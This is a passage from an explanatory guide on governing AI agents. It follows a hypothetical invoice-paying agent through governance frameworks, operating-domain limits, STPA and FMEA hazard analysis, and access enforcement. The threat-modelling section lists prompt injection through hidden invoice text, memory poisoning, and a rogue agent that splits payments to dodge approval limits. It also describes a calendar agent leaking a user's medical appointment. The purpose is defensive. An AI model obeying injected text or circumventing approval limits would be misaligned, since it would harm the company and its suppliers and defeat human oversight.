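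A company like the invoice firm could reasonably start with Singapore's framework to decide what the agent may do and who is responsible for it, then use the agencies' guidance for access and shutdown. It can put off ISO/IEC 42001 certification until a customer asks for it.

### Do agents need a framework of their own?

The six agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber-security frameworks, whereas IMDA has written a separate framework for agents. The agencies' best argument is that an organisation can bring agents into arrangements it already has, such as a register of accounts, reviews of who has access to what and someone on call at night. A separate AI programme would have to duplicate these arrangements, and an agent could be missed by both. Similarly, NIST says it builds on SP 800-53 because many organisations already apply its controls and have processes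 for checking that they work. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency also built on existing guidance in October 2025, when it added an addendum to its guidelines on securing AI systems, according to Computer Weekly.

The best argument for a separate framework is that an agent can do harm without any failure of security. If the invoice agent keeps rejecting invoices with unusual layouts, most of them from small suppliers, a security team would see nothing wrong, because nobody has broken in and no data has leaked. NIST intends its overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and failing to pay a supplier doesn't fit well under any of these. IMDA, by contrast, lists biased or unfair actions among the main risks of agents. Even the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always carry over to agents.

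In practice, though, the two sides overlap. IMDA refers readers to the Cyber Security Agency's addendum for advice on modelling threats, and the six agencies' behaviour class includes failures that involve no attacker. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about who should be in charge, and an organisation can divide that responsibility. The invoice company's security team could manage the agent's accounts, access and logs as it does for other software, while the head of accounts is accountable for whom the agent pays and whom it rejects. A separate framework is more likely to be worthwhile for an organisation that has dozens of agents or uses them to make decisions about people.

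### Can general guidance replace sector rules?

Companies in every industry pay invoices, and an agent that pays them for a hospital can fail in the same ways as one that pays them for a shipping firm. A builder that sells to both would find it expensive to satisfy two regulators that define human approval differently. General guidance also covers organisations outside sector rules. The invoice company isn't a bank, so rules on how banks use AI wouldn't normally apply to its agent.

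Supporters of sector rules can reply that general guidance doesn't settle how much error is acceptable. IMDA puts the domain's tolerance of error first among the factors that determine an agent's impact, but that tolerance varies widely between domains. An agent that wrongly delays 1% of invoices will annoy some suppliers and may put a few in difficulty, while a hospital agent that gets 1% of medicine doses wrong could kill patients. A health regulator that has studied past medication errors is better placed to set the limit than whoever writes a general framework, and has less of a conflict of interest than the firm selling the agent.

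According to Mondaq, Singapore has separate guidelines for finance and healthcare that complement its general AI frameworks, and a data protection law that applies whenever an AI system handles personal data.

General guidance is probably enough where the organisation that sets the limit also bears most of the loss. The invoice company mainly risks its own money, so it has a good reason to choose its limits carefully. That incentive is weaker when the loss falls on suppliers whose invoices the agent wrongly rejects, since they had no say in the limits, and weaker still when it falls on a patient. In those cases somebody other than the operator needs to set the tolerance, and a sector regulator is usually the obvious choice.

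### How far do organisations follow the guidance?

IMDA's case studies show that some organisations apply this kind of advice, but not how many. IMDA invited organisations to submit them, and a firm whose agent had gone badly wrong would have little reason to volunteer. The Dayos case includes the time and money saved but no rate of wrong actions, so a reader can't tell whether sorting requests by risk made the agent safer. The feedback from more than 60 companies shows interest in the framework but doesn't show that they adopted it.

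Commentary by law firms isn't always independent either. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* discloses that the head of the firm's technology practice contributed some of the additions it describes.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents disclose about them, and finds that most share little information about safety or evaluations. It covers builders but not operators. Disclosure is an imperfect measure of practice, because a developer may test thoroughly and publish nothing. The index also appeared before the six agencies published their guidance, so it can't show whether that guidance changed anything.

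It does matter to operators, who often have to choose a supplier from the same public information. If the invoice company wants to know whether its supplier tested the agent against prompt injection, it may have to ask for the results before signing the contract.

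## How are the limits of operation defined?

A supplier's test results are useful only if the buyer knows which conditions they cover. An agent that made no mistakes on 500 English invoices may do badly on Polish ones. Builders of driverless vehicles face the same problem with roads and weather, so they write down an *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the system should work safely.

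### Road type, weather and speed

The engineering body SAE International defines the term "operational design domain" (ODD) in J3016, its classification of driving automation. The 2018 definition, which the British standards body BSI reproduces in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), covers the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on geography, time of day, traffic and the environment.

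Domains differ widely between vehicles. *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from the vehicle-testing standards association ASAM, contrasts a slow shuttle on set city routes among pedestrians and cyclists with a system that drives only on four-lane divided motorways in dry weather. The shuttle could be unsafe on the motorway even though there are no pedestrians there.

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), a standard for specifying these domains, sorts their attributes into three groups. *Scenery* is whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions and the road surface. *Environmental conditions* include rain, light and the data connection. *Dynamic elements* are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard is mainly for vehicles that drive themselves only under some conditions, since a vehicle that could drive anywhere would have an unlimited domain.

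The table shows a possible domain for a small shuttle. It builds on Standardland's *ODD* entry, which gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates in a fixed area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The other limits and all the detection methods are hypothetical.

| Group | Attribute | Permitted range | How the shuttle detects a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Mapped city streets in one district | Compares its position with a stored map |
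| Environmental conditions | Rainfall | Up to 5 mm an hour | Rain sensor |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Daylight | Light sensor and clock |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but no trams | Cameras and recognition software |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed | Up to 25 mph | Wheel sensors |

The shuttle measures each attribute repeatedly and compares it with the permitted range. This is fairly easy for rain. The builder might set a warning at 4 mm an hour, so that the shuttle has time to pull over before the rain reaches the limit. Traffic is harder, because the shuttle has to recognise a tram to detect the breach, and its software may never have been trained to do so. ISO 34503 doesn't cover monitoring requirements, so the builder has to decide how to detect each breach and how often to check.

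Guidance from the University of York asks developers to show that the vehicle is safe within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions may need to narrow them. If the shuttle brakes too late on wet roads, for example, the developer could lower the rain limit to 1 mm until the brakes improve.

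### The conditions a system actually meets

An operational design domain describes the conditions a system is designed to handle, which may be quite different from those it will face. ISO calls the conditions a vehicle will face in service the *target operational domain*, and those around it at a given moment the *current operational domain*. If the shuttle's city has heavy rain on 20 days a year, those days belong to the target domain but not to the design domain. The operator can suspend the service on those days, pay the builder to extend the design domain, or choose a drier city.

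ISO 34503 notes that the target domain will often be larger than the design domain, but it also treats the target domain as a requirement that the design domain should cover. An operator would want full coverage but will rarely get it. The standard acknowledges that in practice no definition will cover everything a vehicle may meet, so it calls for an objective boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it.

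It also recommends testing outside the domain as well as inside it, to make sure nobody can use the vehicle where it isn't designed to operate. A tester should drive the shuttle towards the edge of its district and check that it won't go any further.

### Extending the idea to other AI systems

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency already applies the concept to any AI-based system, according to Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*.

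Khlaaf (2023) made an early proposal for a general version in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without knowing its use, because it has too many possible uses, and so too many possible risks. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. Likewise, a developer who wants to deploy one model in several fields would need a risk assessment for each.

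Khlaaf's version has five categories of attributes. For the invoice agent, the *application* is finance. The *users and agents* include the clerks, the suppliers whose data the agent handles, and whoever reviews its work, with a description of the reviewer's role. The *vector* is the part of the system through which harm could enter or spread, such as training data, the model or an interface. *Protected characteristics*, such as disability or ethnic origin, identify people who often suffer most from AI failures. *Assets* are what the organisation could lose, including money and data.

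Khlaaf uses these categories mainly to find hazards. They work well for that, but most of them don't set a boundary that would tell an agent when to stop. For example, "protected characteristics" doesn't define a range that an agent could leave, unlike a shuttle's permitted rainfall range.

*Permission* is a more useful addition for setting boundaries. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built on language models, describes a robot that can navigate a crowded hospital corridor but that hospital policy bars from the corridor at certain hours. During those hours, the corridor is outside the robot's domain. The paper also allows conditional limits, such as letting the robot enter a poorly lit corridor if it stays below a set speed. Both ideas also apply to office software. For example, a company can forbid its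 invoice agent to pay a new supplier at midnight, even though the agent may be technically able to do so.

### Deriving the limits from data

Experts usually define the operating domain early in development, which is difficult when its limits depend on each other. For instance, a safe landing speed depends on the weather. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead derive the domain from records of past operation.

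Their method treats each recorded condition as a point in a space of measurements. Around each point xᵢ it places a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines them into one score for any new condition x:

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

If a new condition gets scores of 0.6 and 0.5 from two recorded points and 0 from all the others, its combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It counts as inside the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers hold back some valid records and decide what share of valid records the method may wrongly exclude. If they also have examples of forbidden conditions, they narrow the nearby functions until those examples score below a set maximum.

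The researchers tested the method on artificial domains with known shapes and on data for the two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 recorded points for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. They then scored a million new points for each part and compared the results with the known domain.

More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. Accepting every point would have been correct for 79% of points for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal. But with a threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid records, the method identified only 59% of the points inside the domain for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal. The 10% rate applied to conditions like those in the records, which did not cover large parts of the domain.

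The method did much better than drawing the smallest shape without dents or holes around all the data. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical data, that shape wrongly included 55% of test points from the missing region. The method included 4%, and this fell to about 0.5% once the researchers marked the region's points as forbidden.

These results show that the method can reproduce a known boundary cautiously, but not that conditions inside the boundary are safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived domain shows where data are dense. If the invoice company applied the method to three years of payments, undetected fraud would help define normal operation, while an honest supplier's first invoice might fall outside the domain. The researchers also didn't test what happens when conditions change after data collection. The method would be most useful to the company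 for drafting limits on amounts and dates, which a clerk could then correct.

### A job description for an agent

Park, whose equipment-monitoring agent appeared earlier, proposes writing an agent's limits as a job description, like a new employee's. The description has five parts: the mission, the workplace (the systems and people the agent deals with), the scope of the agent's authority, the information it should use, and how to confirm that it has done the job.

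Park gives the example of a business-travel agent that may make provisional bookings and submit draft payments within company limits. It must block bookings that break the travel policy, such as an unauthorised business-class seat. To confirm a booking, it watches the mailbox for the ticket and then asks the traveller to approve the itinerary.

The format is easy for a manager to fill in. Unlike a vehicle's domain, it covers the agent's purpose and permitted actions as well as where it works. Some entries are harder to check than others. Software can compare a fare class with the travel policy, but it can't check whether the agent has the "senior-level professionalism" that the same description requires. Park is still looking for partners to test the approach in practice.

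### The invoice agent's domain

The company can combine the vehicle builders' objective boundaries with Park's idea of stated authority. All the limits in the table are hypothetical.

| Limit | Check that software can run | Example of what the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Known suppliers only | The payee's number is on the approved supplier list. | A dishonest employee added a sham company to the list. |
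| Invoices up to €2,000 | The amount in the payment request is no more than €2,000. | A supplier splits a €3,900 bill into two invoices. |
| Bank details unchanged for 90 days | The last change on the supplier's record is at least 90 days old, and the account in the request matches the record. | A fraudster changes the details and waits three months. |
| Four named tools: read invoices, search orders, look up suppliers, schedule payments | The name of the requested tool is on the list. | The agent uses the payment tool to pay the same invoice twice. |
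| Working hours, 9 to 5 from Monday to Friday | The server's clock and the company's holiday calendar both show working time. | A false invoice arrives at ten on a Tuesday morning. |

The domain determines which invoices the agent may handle, and the approval rule from the earlier example of human control still determines which of its payments a clerk must release. That rule held payments for 30 days after a change of bank details. The new 90-day limit keeps those invoices away from the agent, so the hold is now only a backup in case the domain check fails.

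The target domain is everything that arrives in the mailbox. Suppose that of the 2,000 invoices a week, 120 are above €2,000, 50 come from new suppliers and 30 involve recently changed bank details, with no overlap. Staff then process those 200 invoices themselves, which takes about 17 hours a week at five minutes each. The company could save some of that time by raising the limit to €3,000, but it would first need evidence that the agent handles larger invoices well.

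Precise limits are also easy to test. A tester can submit invoices for €2,000 and €2,001, and invoices from suppliers who changed their bank details 89 and 90 days ago. The software should accept the €2,000 invoice and the one with the 90-day-old change, and reject the other two.

### Can anyone list what an agent will read?

None of the limits in the table covers the wording of an invoice, which illustrates the main objection to using operational design domains for agents. Language, unlike rain, doesn't vary along a scale that a sensor can measure. A fraudster who wants the agent to change a bank account can phrase the request in thousands of ways, translate it or hide it in white text, and the company can't list every version. Tools also produce unexpected input. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, they often time out, change their data formats or return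 values unlike any the agent has encountered before.

One reply is that vehicle builders can't list every situation either. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that engineers can reduce uncertainty about the open world but never eliminate it, whether or not the system uses AI. In their hypothetical example, the domain includes both pedestrians and parked vehicles, but the specification doesn't mention that a parked vehicle can hide a pedestrian. The car may then pass a parked vehicle too fast to stop when somebody steps out from behind it.

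This reply shows that an incomplete domain can still be useful, but it understates the difficulty for agents. A fraudster can study an agent and choose the words most likely to mislead it, whereas no one controls the weather to make a car fail. A gap in the list of inputs is therefore more dangerous for an agent that reads outsiders' messages than for a shuttle in the rain.

Limits on actions avoid much of this problem because the company can list four tools and a maximum payment, even though it can't list every misleading sentence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* recommends restricting an agent's tools so that it can't take irreversible actions, such as external payments, unless a human authorises them or the system can verifiably reverse them. Vehicle domains already include limits on actions, such as a limit on the shuttle's speed, which it can control, unlike the rain.

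The invoice limit shows why the difference matters. If software checks the amount on the invoice, and the agent then misreads €1,500 as €15,000, the invoice passes and the company overpays by €13,500. If software checks the amount in the payment request, it refuses the payment whatever caused the mistake. (A later section explains how to enforce such limits.)

But action limits don't prevent harm from permitted actions. The agent could pay a real supplier €400 twice without breaking any limit in the table. The limits also don't prevent harm from doing nothing, such as leaving an honest supplier unpaid for weeks.

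Action limits are also much weaker for agents with broad tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need, from general-purpose agents with widely applicable tools. The invoice agent is domain-specific, so a list of its tools shows much of what it can do. A general-purpose agent might have a command line, which lets it delete files, send data or install programs. Listing "command line" as a permitted tool hardly limits the agent, and listing every safe command may be as hard as listing every safe sentence.

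Input limits have a different weakness, because dangerous content can arrive from a permitted source in a permitted format. They are still worth having because they keep an agent within the conditions its builder tested. If Polish invoices start to arrive and the agent misreads them, many of its payments may be wrong even if they all stay below €2,000. A simple language check would send these invoices to a clerk. But a check that worked under the original conditions may give wrong answers once those conditions drift. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* identifies this as an open problem.

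For the invoice agent, the company should rely on action limits to cap its losses and use a few simple input limits, such as sender, file type and language, to keep the agent on familiar work.

Some limits will be missing from both lists because nobody has written them down. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, distinguish explicit constraints, such as regulations, from implicit ones found only in professional judgement and habit. They also separate hard constraints, which a system must satisfy, from soft ones, which allow exceptions. Software can most easily enforce constraints that are both explicit and hard. In one of their case studies, auditors working with an AI model found inconsistencies in their written criteria and revised them.

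The invoice company probably has unwritten rules too. Its clerks may know not to pay a building contractor until somebody has inspected the work. Before launch, the company could give the clerks two weeks of invoices that fall inside the agent's domain and ask which they would refuse to pay. If they refuse an invoice for a reason that software can check, such as a missing inspection record, the company can add a limit to the table. If the reason depends on judgement, invoices of that kind should stay with the clerks.

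## How are hazards found before deployment?

Asking clerks which invoices they would refuse reveals problems people have already met. An agent can also fail in ways no clerk has seen, so the company needs a more systematic search before launch. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and ask how each one can break. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), they ask how an action could be unsafe even when every part works. In *threat modelling*, they ask what an attacker would want and could reach.

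Khlaaf distinguishes between "hazard", "risk" and "threat", which people often use interchangeably. For example, a wrong account number on a supplier's record is a hazard. The risk is the probability and severity of the loss it could cause. A fraudster's e-mail asking for the account number to be changed is a threat.

### How each part can break

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from hardware engineering. For each part, the team records how it can fail, the cause, the effect and how anyone would notice. Many teams then score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores.

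Suppose the invoice agent's text-extraction tool misses a decimal point and reads €150.00 as €15,000. The team might score this 6 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which multiply to 48. The detection score is low because the payment tool refuses anything above €2,000. A wrong bank account that goes unnoticed for weeks might score 8 × 1 × 6, which is also 48, though few managers would consider the two equally urgent.

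The frequency score is the hardest to justify. Engineers can measure how often a valve wears out, but Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic. A design flaw causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Leveson and Thomas add in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that analysing parts separately works only if they operate independently and without feedback loops. An agent has a feedback loop because every tool's result goes back to the model and affects its next step. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a manual analysis of 385 faults from 40 software repositories, found that failures rarely stayed within one component.

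*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI. It links each failure to typical causes, observable signals and controls, and adds planning and action failures for agents. With little effort, the invoice company could use this version to cover ordinary breakdowns, such as a tool that times out or a bank that changes its data format.

### When every part works

Leveson and Thomas describe several accidents in which nothing broke. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, as expected, but the software requirements didn't mention them. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

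STPA is a four-step method that treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines give commands and receive feedback, and harm can follow when a command doesn't suit the situation.

The team starts with *losses*, the outcomes that somebody wants to avoid. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, suggest listing everyone the agent affects, writing down what each person values and turning each value into a loss. The company values its money, so one loss is money it can't recover (L1). Suppliers value prompt payment, so another is an honest supplier left unpaid after the due date (L2). The team then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses:

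- H1: A scheduled payment names an account that the supplier doesn't control (L1, L2).
- H2: A scheduled payment is for something the company doesn't owe (L1).
- H3: A valid invoice is close to its due date, with no payment scheduled and no clerk working on it (L2).

A fraudulent e-mail isn't on the list because the company can't stop people from sending one and can only control how its own system responds.

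The second step is a diagram of who controls what, shown here as a table.

| Controller | Command | Recipient | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of accounts | Suspend or restart the agent | Agent | Reports and complaints |
| Accounts clerk | Release, reject or cancel a payment | Payment tool | Queue of held payments |
| Accounts clerk | Change a bank account | Supplier list | Message that the list has saved the change |
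| Agent | Schedule a payment | Payment tool | Accepted, refused, held or timed out |
| Payment tool | Send a payment | Bank | Bank's status message |

The third row already shows a gap. The clerk learns that the list has saved the new account number, but not whether the account belongs to the supplier.

In the third step, the team looks for *unsafe control actions*. For each command, it asks what would happen if the controller didn't give it, gave it in the wrong situation, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. The next table shows this analysis for the agent's command to schedule a payment.

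| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent neither schedules payment of a valid invoice nor passes it to a clerk before the due date. | H3 |
| Given | The agent schedules a payment to a fraudster's account, or pays an invoice twice. | H1, H2 |
| Mistimed | The agent schedules a payment just before a clerk records that the supplier has lost control of its account. | H1 |
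| Wrongly prolonged | The agent keeps paying monthly instalments after the last one was due. | H2 |

The team should do the same for commands that people give. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) analyzes an agent that flags bomb threats in chat messages. Its human supervisor might withdraw an inadequate agent too late, or return it to service mistakenly believing it is safe. At the invoice company, where the agent handles about 1,800 of the 2,000 weekly invoices, suspending the agent an hour late would let it handle another 45.

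The fourth step is to work out why a controller might take each unsafe action. Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier asks a clerk to update a bank account, and the clerk enters the new number correctly. The company's operating limits keep that supplier's invoices away from the agent for 90 days, but the real supplier sends none in that time, so nobody has a reason to call. On day 91 an invoice arrives, the account matches the record, and the agent schedules the payment. The list, the agent and the payment tool all worked as designed, but the design mistakenly treated an old change as a confirmed one.

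This scenario leads to a requirement:

*R1. The supplier list shall mark a new bank account as unconfirmed until a second employee has called the supplier on a number that was on file before the request. The payment tool shall refuse to pay an unconfirmed account, however old the change is.*

In the mistimed action, the agent schedules a payment to a supplier at ten on Monday, and the tool waits 24 hours before sending it. At two, the supplier reports that criminals have taken over its account, and a clerk blocks the account number. The tool still sends the money on Tuesday because it checked the account only on Monday, before the block.

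*R2. The payment tool shall compare the account with the supplier list again immediately before sending each payment, and shall hold the payment if the account is blocked or no longer matches.*

In a third scenario, the bank accepts a payment of €400, but its confirmation is lost. The tool correctly reports a timeout, the agent retries the payment as instructed, and the supplier receives €800.

*R3. The payment tool shall refuse a second payment for the same supplier and invoice number, and shall ask the bank what happened to the first.*

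*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that each requirement traces back to a hazard and a loss. If a manager later wants to drop the second account check to speed up payments, the team can show which loss the check prevents.

### Conditions the system can't handle

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm that occurs when a system works as designed but its design or performance isn't good enough for the conditions it meets. For example, low sun can hide a pedestrian from a working camera. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed brake controller.

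Engineers call these *triggering conditions*. They address known ones by improving the design or restricting where the vehicle may drive, and they look for others through testing and monitoring.

This approach suits learned systems because nobody writes a rule for every input. A trained model produces an answer even for inputs unlike anything in its training data, and if the answer is wrong, there may be no broken part to replace. Nolte and colleagues add that a slight change in the input can change the output significantly, and that models with up to trillions of parameters are too complex for engineers to understand by inspection.

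The invoice company isn't bound by a vehicle standard, but it can look for triggering conditions too. One candidate is a credit note, which looks like an invoice but reduces what the company owes. If the agent pays a €600 credit note instead of deducting it, the company is €1,200 worse off. The team could collect unusual documents like this from past years and either test the agent on them or send them to a clerk.

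### What an attacker could do

In threat modelling, the team lists what people might want from the system, where they can reach it, what they could do from there and what would stop them. A fraudster wants money and can reach the agent's mailbox. A dishonest employee can edit the supplier list, so he doesn't need to trick the agent.

Security teams often use a checklist called STRIDE, which covers threats such as impersonation, tampering and denial of service. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a threat model of a network-monitoring agent, argues that STRIDE and similar methods can't follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. It uses MAESTRO, a seven-layer framework from the Cloud Security Alliance. *AAGATE* (2025) shows how a team can assign each component of a system to one of those layers before looking for risks.

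Published lists can also help identify threats. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that OWASP's 2025 list for language models may miss attacks specific to agents. According to the security firm NeuralTrust, OWASP published a list for agents, dated 2026, on 9 December 2025. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes this list in an AI governance framework. The table pairs each entry with a hypothetical example.

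| OWASP entry | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to pay another account. |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | An attacker gets the agent to collect every supplier's bank details. |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A thief uses the agent's credentials to schedule payments. |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the text-extraction tool contains malicious code. |
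| Unexpected code execution | An attachment runs a program on the agent's server. |
| Memory and context poisoning | The agent stores a false note that a supplier never needs order numbers. |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | A fake purchasing agent confirms an order that nobody placed. |
| Cascading failures | One wrong exchange rate affects hundreds of payments. |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A clerk approves a false invoice because the agent called it routine. |
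| Rogue agents | The agent splits payments to avoid the approval limit. |

These threats can combine. Straiker's *OWASP just released its first top 10 for agentic AI* describes a hijacked goal that leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures, which people miss because they trust the agent's confident output. A team should therefore trace how each threat could lead to a loss instead of checking each entry separately.

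TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the list is based on real incidents, which is good evidence that the threats exist but not of how common they are. The list concentrates on security, so it has no entry for an honest supplier's invoice that goes unread or a credit note that the agent pays by mistake. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* advertises monitoring against tool misuse and privilege abuse, but a company protected against all ten threats could still fail to pay its suppliers.

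Staged attacks can miss hazards in a similar way. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPASec of AIE* (2026), a slide deck from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, reports that staged attacks on generative AI tend to target the model instead of the whole system and have little connection to real-world harm. The slides recommend STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA that starts by identifying the losses to prevent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both STPA and STPA-Sec for agents.

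### How well do these methods work on agents?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. They helped develop the method, so independent evidence would be more convincing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), however, describes STPA as labour-intensive and identifies cost as the main obstacle to its use.

Doshi and colleagues applied STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send e-mails. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's coworkers why, although no tool has failed and nobody has attacked the agent. The researchers derived requirements and turned them into rules that software could enforce, such as blocking any e-mail that contains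 information that should be kept private from its recipient.

The researchers then used Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for counterexamples up to a set size. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. However, every piece of information in the model already had a privacy label. A real system would need a reliable way to assign those labels, and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules.

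In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA to identify eight hazards of a coding agent inside a company that develops advanced AI. They reconstructed a generic company from public documents and assumed it already had access controls, monitoring and human code review. In one scenario, safety staff correctly decide to stop the agent, but the approval procedure takes so long that the harm happens first.

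They also used two related methods. In the first, they checked published safety frameworks for missing responsibilities and made about 50 findings. For example, the frameworks named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. In the second, they looked at how ordinary work can weaken safeguards even when nothing fails. For instance, monitoring that staff had tuned to an old model might become inadequate overnight when a new model arrives.

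The study identified plausible hazards that tests of the model alone would miss, but Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to confirm that these hazards occur in any real company. They acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have produced a different set. *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, a set of slides on an MIT website, proposes a more formal structure for the fourth step to reduce this dependence on the analyst.

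An alternative is to search the agent's code automatically. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents APSIS, a program that converts the connections between an agent's steps into a graph and checks it for known error patterns before anything runs. In one such error, two agents kept passing work to each other in a loop, which cost a company $47,000. The researchers collected 861 issue reports from 13 software frameworks and classed 783 as workflow bugs. On a test set of 135 buggy workflows and their corrected versions, APSIS found 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It also found 36 previously unknown bugs in real workflows.

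Such a check takes 0.7 seconds per workflow, so the company could run it after every code change. But the researchers counted only bugs that leave a visible trace in the workflow, so the 84% doesn't apply to hazards in general. For example, APSIS might catch a workflow that requests a clerk's approval at the wrong point, but it wouldn't detect that nobody had called a supplier about a new bank account.

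Language models can also help write an STPA or an FMEA, but they introduce problems. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) finds that they score severity, frequency and detection inconsistently, so people have to check the scores. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to such a tool. One hazard it found was that a misleading system description could steer the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest scenarios and warn that this can skew which ones analysts consider. A team could reasonably write its own list first, then use a model to add to it.

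### Which hazards come first?

A small team may find more hazards than it can deal with before launch. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The ratings below are hypothetical.

| Action | Impact | Likelihood | Reversibility | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the wrong supplier | Low | Measurable in tests | Easy | Low |
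| Schedule a payment with a misread amount | Up to €2,000 | About 0.3% of invoices | Easy for 24 hours, then hard | Medium |
| Schedule a payment because of hidden text | Up to €5,000 per supplier a week without approval | Unknown | Easy for 24 hours, then almost impossible | High |
| Change a bank account because of a false request | Every later payment to that supplier | Unknown | Easy to correct the record, hard to recover the money | Highest |

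The 0.3% comes from a test in which the agent misread three amounts in 1,000 past invoices. At 1,800 invoices a week, that is about five errors a week. If new invoices resemble the old ones, the true figure could still be anywhere from about one to 16 a week (at 95% confidence), because the test found so few errors. Even this wide range is useful for planning how many payments to check.

No test can provide a similar rate for hidden text, because a fraudster who finds wording that works will use it again. Even for hardware, estimates can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards, because without operational data the numbers would have looked more reliable than they were.

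The company still has to set priorities. Where it can't estimate likelihood, it should write "unknown" instead of "low", assume that the event will happen, and rank the action by impact and reversibility. It can often limit the impact even when the likelihood is unknown, as the €5,000 weekly limit on unapproved payments to one supplier does. (A later section explains how approval rules follow from this ranking.)

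The invoice agent can't currently do what the last row of the table describes, because it has no tool for changing bank accounts. Such a tool might save the clerks an hour a week. But a single false request could redirect every later payment to a supplier, and the company can't estimate how often such requests would succeed, so it should leave these changes to people.

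## What access should the system have, and how is it enforced?

The invoice agent has no tool for changing bank accounts, so nothing written in an invoice can make it change one. If the company had instead given it the tool with the instruction "never change a supplier's bank details", the agent would probably comply most of the time. But the model processes that instruction much as it processes the invoices, as text that influences its output, so a persuasive e-mail could outweigh it.

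*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating an agent that controls instruments as a fallible operator rather than a safety controller. Written instructions "do not constitute enforceable safety boundaries", because the model may misinterpret or misapply them.

Even a small failure rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an agent ignores 99% of fraudulent instructions and a fraudster sends 100 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A fraudster who learns from each failure would do better. Anthropic notes that any probabilistic defence misses some attacks, and it tries to contain its own agents by restricting what they can do.

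A check in separate software limits an agent only if the agent can't alter or bypass it. If the payment tool refuses anything above €2,000 but the agent's login also works on the bank's website, the agent could exceed the limit there. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* suggests placing a common lock on every route that can change an instrument's state, as close as possible to the point that agents, people and scripts all share. For payments, that point is the bank account, so the company should ask the bank to enforce a limit too.

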